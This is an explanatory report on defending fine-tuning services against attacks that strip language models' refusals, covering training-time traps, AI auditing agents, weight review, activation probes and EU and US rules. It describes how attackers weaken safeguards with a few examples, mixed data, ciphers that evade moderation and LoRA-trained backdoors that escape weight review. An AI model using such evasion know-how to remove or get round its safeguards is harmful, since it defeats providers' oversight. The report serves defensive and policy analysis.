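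| Method | Harmful replies, 5% of data harmful | Harmful replies, 25% of data harmful | Average accuracy on the customer's task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Refusals mixed into the data | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

This result is attractive for a provider because an honest customer's model loses only about half a percentage point of accuracy. But the harmful examples and the refusals came from the same collection, which probably helped the defence. The method also depends on the two gradients visibly conflicting. Even when all the customer's data was harmful, the cosine of the angle between them was only −0.16, where −1 would mean they pointed in opposite directions. Training data that weakens refusals without looking like an attack might produce less conflict, and so less protection.

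Like SEAM, *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets a trap in the model before any customer trains it. The method simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the original weights so that the step would push the model towards repeating a single word, whatever the input. If an attacker keeps training on harmful data, the model gradually becomes useless. Training on harmless data did not trigger the trap. A mix of harmful and harmless data triggered it more slowly than purely harmful data did, and a provider with a working filter should expect attackers to use such a mix.

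Altering the training requires control of the machines, so an open-weight developer can't impose it. Unlike with screening, the provider may also never find out that a customer tried to attack the model. A provider that relied on SafeGrad alone would go on serving that customer.

### Testing the finished model

Testing a model after fine-tuning can reveal damage to its safeguards from any cause, including harmless training data. The developer of an open-weight model can test versions it has altered itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but not versions that attackers keep private.

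OpenAI's 13 categories include hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence, propaganda and advice on committing crimes. Microsoft's four are violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The areas where harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards most in the 2023 tests, such as malware and fraud, don't fit easily into Microsoft's categories. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests.

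The provider also has to test every version that a customer could use. OpenAI saves usable copies of the model from the last three passes through the training data. Microsoft lets customers pause a job and use the partly trained model, but evaluates it first.

#### Auditing a whole job

A fixed set of questions can miss a model that misbehaves only in circumstances the attacker has chosen. Egler and colleagues therefore tried using an AI agent to investigate one fine-tuning job at a time. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, design its own tests and run code. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted any score above a chosen threshold as an alarm.

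They used it to audit thirteen models trained through OpenAI's service, eight malicious and five harmless, twenty times each. The table shows how often it caught the malicious models when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of the audits of harmless ones.

| What the auditor could use | Caught, 1% false alarms | Caught, 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A standard set of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
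| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The training data and both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the job | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of all the data and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The best result at 1% corresponds to 90 alarms in 160 audits of malicious models. Each of the eight attacks set off some alarms, though content moderation had caught none of the attacks. Reading the data helped most when the auditor could also use what it had learned to test the model. A hosted provider is the only defender with access to both the data and the model.

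The 56.2% is fragile, however. When the auditor had everything except the ability to run code, it caught only 4.2% at the 1% threshold, but 59.5% at the 5% threshold, almost the same as with code. Such a large drop at only one threshold suggests that a few high scores for harmless models caused it. Each setup included only a hundred audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm, and a standard confidence interval would allow a true rate as high as 5%. The five harmless datasets are also a poor sample of what customers upload.

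Results were steadier when ten auditors examined each job and a supervising agent reviewed their reports. With access to the data and both models, this setup caught 49.4% of malicious jobs without any false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor. But it costs at least ten times as much, and Egler and colleagues already consider the cost of a single audit an obstacle.

Sonnet 4 is a 2025 model, and a newer one would probably do better. Attackers can also adapt. The researchers tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they think a skilled attacker might succeed.

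#### Looking at the weights

A provider can also compare the weights before and after training. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had a language model review a one-page summary of the weight changes and a short description of the fine-tuning's purpose. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 models with a hidden behaviour and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. That rate is better supported than the 1% in the auditing study because it comes from hundreds of separately trained models.

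But the reviewer flagged none of the 48 models that Bulut had trained with LoRA to have a hidden behaviour. This is a serious weakness because LoRA is widely used. With another check, which briefly ran the original and altered models on six example tasks, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 trained with LoRA. All of these models were tiny, with 270 million weights, and the hidden behaviour affected the code they wrote, not their refusals. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the method.

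A written description is useful on its own because a provider could ask each customer what the training should change, then look more closely at any other large change.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Most fine-tuning customers are presumably honest, and this makes even a low rate of false alarms a problem. Take some illustrative figures. A provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are malicious, and its check catches 60% of malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Then

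true alarms = 10 × 0.60 = 6

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only 6 of the 106 alarms are real, or about one in eighteen. Using the published 56.2% instead of 60% lowers the proportion slightly. The result depends mostly on how common attacks are, which none of these studies estimates.

| Malicious jobs per 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
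| 10 | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| 100 | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 87% |

If the provider in the example rejected every flagged job, it would turn away about a hundred honest customers to stop six attackers, and four attackers would still get through. It would do better to have a person review each flagged job. Reviewing 106 jobs is far less work than reviewing 10,000, and the reviewer could ask the customer what the data is for.

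A second automatic check on the flagged jobs helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would clear almost all the honest customers, leaving about one flagged, but it would also clear about two of the six attackers. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because an unusual but honest dataset can look suspicious to any checker.

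Some false alarms also contain useful information. One of the harmless models in the auditing study had been fine-tuned on text in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. Afterwards it occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't much use. Egler and colleagues count an alarm about such a model as an error, but a provider might prefer to warn the customer and offer to repair the weakened refusals.

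Customers of real services have also run into apparent false alarms. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a version of GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuned to plan data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety test. The developer then trained again with the same settings on an older dataset that had previously passed, and that model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had made a change to stop this from happening again. A business that depends on its fine-tuned model has good reason to switch providers if the same data can pass a check once and fail it later.

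### Monitoring use

If an attacker gets past the earlier checks, the provider still sees each request to the fine-tuned model and each reply. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) built the CIFR benchmark to compare ways of using this information. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on harmless and malicious datasets, then measured how well four monitors could recognise harmful requests. The ranges below cover seven malicious and seven harmless test sets.

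| Monitor | Harmful requests caught, malicious fine-tuning | Correct verdicts, harmless fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% to 0.2% | 66% to 99.8% |
| A separate, unaltered language model | 46% to 100% | 83% to 99.7% |
| The fine-tuned model, judging its own requests | 87% to 99.9% | 86% to 99.9% |
| A probe of the model's internal activity | 97% to 100% | 99.6% to 100% |

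A probe is a very simple classifier. When a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The probe takes the list from one layer, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the request is harmful. The provider decides how to use that probability. It could, for example, block requests above a threshold and send those just below it to a person. Running a probe takes hardly any extra computation, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which a provider has when it hosts the model.

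The probe did well partly because Youstra and colleagues trained it on several fine-tuned versions of the model. It also caught 96.8% to 99.5% of harmful requests in three kinds of attack left out of its training. But a probe trained only on ordinary harmful requests did much worse, so the first probe might still miss an attack very unlike those in its training. The researchers didn't test it against attackers who knew about it and tried to avoid it.

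These rates are per request, so they can't be compared with the auditing agent's rates, which are per job. An attacker who wants a lot of help has to send many requests, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice. Those extra chances help only if the monitor can detect that kind of request. The moderation tool caught almost nothing, however many requests there were. False alarms also add up. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, a customer who sends a million requests a day will cause a thousand false alarms. It therefore makes more sense to act on a pattern of alarms from one account than on any single alarm.

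Monitoring also gives the provider another option for the 106 flagged jobs in the earlier example. The provider can let a customer it has doubts about use the model under closer monitoring. An honest customer loses little, and an attacker has to avoid misusing the model for as long as the closer monitoring lasts. But to stop someone who needs only one or two answers, the monitor would have to block harmful requests before the model replies.

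### Withdrawing the model

OpenAI keeps the weights of models fine-tuned through its service, so it can shut them down, even though it told customers in its 2024 announcement that these models "remain entirely under your control". Its shutdown schedule shows that it can end every fine-tuned version of GPT-4o on a single day, and it could disable one attacker's version much sooner. It can't do this with fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, because anyone can download that model's weights and run them elsewhere.

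Withdrawing access doesn't undo harm already done. An attacker keeps every answer the model gave, could use those answers to train an open-weight model, and may come back under another account.

Services that let customers download the finished weights give up this last check. Together AI, for example, advertises "custom models you own". Once a customer has downloaded a model, the provider can no longer monitor or withdraw it, so it has to do any screening and testing beforehand.

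## What law and guidance ask of those who offer fine-tuning

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 expressly tells a company to screen fine-tuning data or to test a customer's finished model. OpenAI and Microsoft run such checks under their own policies. Both laws deal mainly with whoever first develops a powerful model, and they leave much less settled about those who change it afterwards. Up to five parties can have a part in a fine-tuned model:

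- the developer who publishes a model's weights, such as Alibaba or Z.ai
- the company that fine-tunes its own model for customers, such as OpenAI
- the company that fine-tunes other developers' open-weight models, such as Together AI
- the platform that hosts altered models, such as Hugging Face
- the customer who supplies the training data and uses the result

### The texts and their legal force

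The AI Act sets duties for the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act applies wherever the provider is based, so it covers a Chinese company whose model Europeans can download. Providers must generally document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

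Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must test the models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add other models.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

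The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. This deadline applies to the four GPT models that existing customers can still fine-tune, though OpenAI will close its own fine-tuning service before then.

The EU revised the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a law the Council approved in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* says the law delays some duties, simplifies others for smaller organisations, and widens restrictions on harmful uses such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Commission's powers over model providers still took effect on the original date.

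The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures, and a company that signs it can show compliance by following it. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own measures and may get more requests for information, including about changes to its models. Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories should choose safeguards that are robust enough against pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how they release the model, but the chapter has no numerical threshold for how robust is enough.

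California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Making a model available for others to modify counts as deploying it, so the law covers fine-tuning services for these models, but companies choose their own safeguards.

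American federal guidance is voluntary. The main text is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), a second draft published in January 2025 by NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST took comments until 15 March 2025 and seems not to have issued a final version. The draft relies partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST lists evaluations of open-weight models among the center's 2026 work.

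| Party | Required | Recommended | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer who publishes weights | Documentation, with exemptions for free open-source models; testing and risk reduction if the model has systemic risk | Test a fine-tuned version; release in stages | How well safeguards must resist fine-tuning |
| Company that fine-tunes its own model | The developer's duties, which probably extend to customers' versions | Consider when to allow fine-tuning; monitor use | Which checks to run, and how good they must be |
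| Company that fine-tunes others' open-weight models | Usually nothing specific to fine-tuning | General advice for cloud companies and for those who adapt models | Almost everything |
| Platform that hosts altered models | No provider duties for models that others upload | Rules against misuse; monitoring and reporting | Whether to remove a model only because it lacks refusals |
| Customer | Usually no provider duties; ordinary law, and the rules for any AI product they build | Check safeguards before using the model | Who answers for accidental damage |

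### The one-third test

A customer who modifies a model can become the provider of a new one, but only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). Under the Commission's indicator, the customer probably becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer fine-tunes it on a million tokens. Then

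original training = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

one third of that = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

fine-tuning = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations

The fine-tuning falls short of the threshold by a factor of five million. Both calculations use the same number of weights, so the threshold is equivalent to training on a third of the original tokens, or five trillion. Training on that many would cost $125 million at the $25 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in 2024.

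Even very large attacks stay below the threshold. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion, which is about 1/600 of the amount needed to reach it. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss would also stay below it after spending $1 million, because the original training cost about $4 million.

If a customer can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training took, the Commission replaces the threshold with a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. In the example, the customer could still train on almost 700 billion tokens before reaching the lower of these thresholds.

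The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the test today and calls it primarily forward-looking. It reasons that training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a relative threshold treats small and large models alike. That makes sense for changes that add ability, but not for the removal of refusals. Ten examples can be enough to remove them, and doing so can matter far more to public safety than lengthy training in French law.

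The wording of the guidelines leaves some room for this. A change in systemic risk is enough in principle, computing power is only an indicator, and the Commission promises to assess individual cases. If GLM-5.3 has systemic risk, the Commission could argue that the start-up that began selling it without refusals in August 2026 changed that risk significantly and took on all of a provider's duties. But the FAQ describes the exception much more narrowly, as applying "specifically when" the modification passes the one-third mark, so a company could fairly say that it had relied on that figure.

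A much lower threshold would probably do little good. Someone who removes a model's refusals in order to commit a crime won't file documents about it, while thousands of honest businesses would have to. The Commission has tried to keep the burden small even for those above the threshold. They have to document only their own changes and new training data, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case they also take on the heavier duties.

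In practice, responsibility stays with the original provider. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effect of smaller modifications. After three years of published attacks, a provider could hardly claim that it didn't foresee a customer removing a model's refusals with a few examples.

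### Developers who publish weights

Under the guidelines, a provider can ask the Commission to take a model out of the systemic-risk class, which carries heavier duties. The decision depends on the model's abilities, so the provider can't base the request on safeguards such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests. Safeguards count only towards the duty to reduce the risk. This rule fits the evidence on fine-tuning particularly well.

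The weakness is in deciding which models the class covers. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, so the total was probably below 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If so, the Act didn't presume that the model had systemic risk, and OpenAI's unusually thorough tests went beyond what the law required. The Commission could still have placed the model in the class by a separate decision.

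Open-weight developers below that line have few duties under the Act. If they release a model under a free and open-source licence and don't charge for it, they don't have to produce most of the documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but neither requirement addresses fine-tuning attacks.

The conditions for the exemption also limit what a cautious developer can do. The Commission accepts reasonable identity checks on people who download the model, and licence terms that restrict dangerous uses. But everyone must be free to modify the model, so a developer that bans people from removing its refusals might lose the exemption. A developer might also lose it by using a technical lock such as SpecDef, which makes further training nearly impossible, because the weights must be published in a form that lets people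 modify the model.

Enforcement is also difficult after release. The Commission can ask a provider to recall a model, which works if the model is hosted but does very little about copies on other people's computers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore focuses its advice on what developers can do before release. It suggests first offering a model through an online interface to learn how people use it, and reminds developers that their options for rolling back a release become "severely limited" once the weights are widely available. It also recommends fine-tuning the model when testing for dangerous capabilities, and allowing for attackers with more resources than the testers had.

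### Companies that fine-tune for customers

When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, either the customer or the hosting company could count as the one who modified it. The customer chose the data, but the company ran the training and holds the resulting model. In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission writes that it will look at each such case separately and that control of the weights may be an important factor.

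On that reading, a company like OpenAI modifies its own model each time a customer runs a fine-tuning job. The Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider of a systemic-risk model would have to keep assessing and reducing the risks of its customers' versions too. This reading seems the fairest, because only the company can inspect both the data and the finished model. But it relies on one cautiously worded footnote, and no court has ruled on it.

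Even then, the duty is to reduce risk by suitable means. A company could argue for cheap data screening or for expensive audits, and the guidelines give no basis for choosing between them. The Code at least requires signatories to decide who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money and computing power. For a fine-tuning service, this should mean that someone outside the sales team can stop a suspicious job.

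Microsoft's position is less clear. It fine-tunes OpenAI's models, whose weights are not public, on its own machines for its own customers. Whether Microsoft modifies them for itself or on OpenAI's behalf could depend on contracts that outsiders haven't seen.

Companies that fine-tune open-weight models for customers have the fewest duties of any business in the chain. They have no specific duty to check the customer, the data or the result, although they are the only ones who can. Together AI, for example, didn't develop Qwen or Kimi, and an ordinary fine-tuning job uses far too little computation to make anyone a new provider. The original developer has no access to the customer, the data or the result.

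American guidance has the same gap. The first draft of NIST AI 800-1 drew criticism from industry. Among the critics, Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), objected that it mainly targeted developers. The second draft added advice for other companies in the supply chain, but it has no entry for companies that sell fine-tuning of other people's models. The closest entries are for cloud companies and "downstream model adapters". The advice for cloud companies is mostly about protecting weights from theft, which is pointless if anyone can download them. Downstream model adapters should consider how their design choices affect misuse.

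Lopez Conte (2026) argues more generally that policy hasn't kept pace with the spread of open models to malicious groups, in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, a commentary for the UN's disarmament research institute. Fine-tuning services are a good example, and lawmakers could address them without restricting the models themselves.

### Hosting platforms and customers

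Under the guidelines, the provider of a model on a public site is the person who uploaded it, not the site. Someone who uploads an altered model usually doesn't become a provider, because removing refusals takes too little computation to qualify. The Act's duties also apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which probably excludes many hobbyists. A popular altered model may therefore well have no provider under the Act except the company whose safeguards somebody removed.

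The platforms' own rules fill part of this gap. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that hosting platforms set up systems to detect and report misuse and write terms of service that reduce it. It also advises developers to work with platforms against versions of their models distributed to increase misuse.

Hugging Face has a content policy and enforces it against some models. Its decisions in 2026 suggest that it looks more at how a model is presented than at whether its refusals have been removed, since it took down a GLM-5.3 version marketed for attacks but left others online. This leaves room for security testers and researchers, but it also lets uploaders avoid enforcement by describing their models more carefully.

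The customer has the clearest responsibility for deliberate misuse, because fraud and hacking are crimes whichever tool someone uses. Responsibility for accidental damage is harder to assign. A company that builds a product on a fine-tuned model can become the provider of an AI system under the Act, with separate duties that depend on the product. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that such companies start from the developer's information about risk and pay particular attention to safeguards and monitoring. To do this, they need to know that the safeguards may have changed. According to *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026), many organisations adopt open-weight models for their low cost, privacy and control without addressing the risks.

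### What a provider owes when prevention fails

Even if no company can prevent every fine-tuning attack, companies might still have a duty to make attacks harder. They might instead have to assume that attacks will succeed and offer fine-tuning only on models that would be safe without refusals. The strictest view is that they shouldn't sell fine-tuning at all.

Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief for Stanford HAI, mostly favour the first answer. The team had carried out the 2023 tests of OpenAI's service, and made four recommendations:

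1. Tell customers that fine-tuning may weaken the original model's safeguards.
2. Encourage companies to share their safety tools, so that customers can restore refusals after fine-tuning.
3. Give safety researchers guidelines and legal protection for responsible testing.
4. Stop treating the choice between open and closed models as the main question, because a closed model with a fine-tuning service has a similar risk profile to an open one.

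The first recommendation takes almost no effort and would help the developers of the school chatbot in the team's example. The second would require more of companies. Henderson and colleagues found that most companies kept their safety methods private even after releasing a model, and argue that nobody should withhold such methods for competitive advantage. They also suggest that companies could use licence agreements to make safety measures a condition of fine-tuning. Much of this is aimed at preventing accidents, and none of it would stop a determined attacker.

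The fourth is only partly right. The brief's claim that open and closed models carry "the same risks" when customers can fine-tune both was a fair summary of how easily fine-tuning removed refusals in 2023. But it leaves out that a hosting company can monitor how a customer uses an altered model and switch it off.

Murphy and colleagues favour the second answer. They propose arguing for safety on the assumption that every safeguard fails completely, so the argument has to rest on what the model can do. They also lean towards the third answer for stronger models, writing that companies should carefully weigh the risks of offering fine-tuning against its benefits as models become more powerful. For companies that do offer it, Murphy and colleagues suggest stricter data filters for models that are easier to alter, and they published tools that companies can use to test their own services.

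The right answer depends on how much harm one successful attacker could do. Suppose ten attackers each try once, and a company's checks have an independent 60% chance of stopping each one. On average the checks stop six, which is a real achievement if the harm is ordinary fraud. But the chance of stopping all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If a single success could contribute to an epidemic, the checks barely change the outcome, and the company needs a model that couldn't help an attacker cause one.

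So a duty to reduce risk is reasonable for models whose worst misuse is limited, and a duty to assume failure for the most capable ones. The difficulty for Murphy's group is proving which kind a model is. Without good public tests of harmful ability, a company that waited for a convincing safety case might never sell fine-tuning of a strong model. Some would accept that result, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute comes close to accepting it when it advises developers to change or delay a release if they can't adequately manage the risk, and to leave a margin of safety for what attackers learn later.

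Its advice on fine-tuning itself is milder. The second draft asks companies to "consider when it is appropriate" to allow fine-tuning through an online interface, because users can train the model to do dangerous tasks or to refuse fewer requests. Guidance quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, apparently from the first draft, warned that allowing such fine-tuning "can significantly limit options to prevent jailbreaking".

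A company can keep selling fine-tuning but restrict its strongest models to customers it has checked. The same guidance suggests limiting risky features to lower-risk users and to settings that are easy to monitor. A hospital or a bank could still get access under these limits, but it would be much harder for a new business with no record or a customer in a country where the company can't verify identities.

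### Could attackers simply use open weights?

A fine-tuning provider can argue that refusing an attacker achieves nothing, because the attacker can download an open-weight model and alter that instead. American guidance gives this argument some support, because its test is how much risk a model adds to what already exists. In a comment to NIST, SIIA (2024) made a similar point about rules for open models, quoting a government report against restrictions that are "unduly stricter" than those on other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

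The objection is weakest for closed models that are better than any open one, because an attacker who removes the refusals from such a model gets capabilities that no open model has. That advantage may not last, since open models are only months behind. Also, the models that companies still let customers fine-tune are rarely their best. The objection is fairly strong for GPT-4o in December 2026, because an attacker could easily do better with a current open model.

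Attackers can get an open-weight model without using a company's fine-tuning service, but having the weights doesn't mean they can train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 GB. Just holding it would take 25 processors with 80 GB of memory each, and full fine-tuning needs several times more memory. An attacker working alone would need a cluster of expensive machines and the skill to make them work together, both of which a fine-tuning service supplies for the price of a job.

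This reply also has weak points, because an attacker can rent a cluster from a cloud company, and someone who only wants a model without refusals can download one of the thousands already available. The service adds most for attackers who want something that nobody has published, such as a large model trained on private data to write fraudulent messages in one company's style or to recover knowledge that the developer filtered out. Those jobs also need the most data, so the provider has more to notice.

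A service also makes it easy to repeat an attack and then run the altered model for thousands of users. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once developers have published a model's weights, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Few companies have enough processors to train the largest models, and those companies are easy to find, so they are a plausible chokepoint for fine-tuning as well.

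The objection therefore justifies lighter duties for services that offer small or old models, but it doesn't justify exempting them. Checking a customer's identity and keeping records costs little compared with training a trillion-weight model. But if only one company did this, it would mainly send attackers to its competitors, so a common rule would achieve more than voluntary restraint. The AI Act doesn't currently contain such a rule.

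### Costs to honest customers and researchers

Every check mainly burdens customers who mean no harm. Henderson and colleagues note that defences for closed models may require the provider to inspect all of a customer's data, even if only by automated means. For a law firm or a clinic, that data can be the most sensitive it holds. False alarms add to the burden.

Strict rules for hosted services could also push these customers towards open weights. Businesses and researchers already like open models because they can run them locally, retrain them and usually pay less, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). The article also cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. A hospital that moves to an open-weight model keeps its records private, but it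 loses the provider's safety tests and may never learn that its own training has weakened the model's refusals.

Researchers who test a fine-tuning service have to behave like attackers, which can get their accounts closed or expose them to legal action. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that companies promise not to sue or restrict researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules for reporting flaws. It also suggests paying researchers who report flaws and giving vetted researchers models with fewer safeguards. Henderson and colleagues want governments to press for similar protection. They add that researchers also need guidelines, because some have published detailed instructions for cyberattacks and links to real malicious websites along with their results.

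These protections are voluntary, and they matter more as providers restrict access to their services. Qi's group could test OpenAI's service in 2023 as ordinary paying customers, but a new research group can't do so now that OpenAI and Microsoft accept only existing customers. Closing a service to new customers also keeps out the people most likely to discover whether the remaining checks work. A regulator could make access for independent testers a condition of offering fine-tuning. The Commission already has the power to evaluate models itself, and says it will take into account that the field of outside evaluators is still developing.
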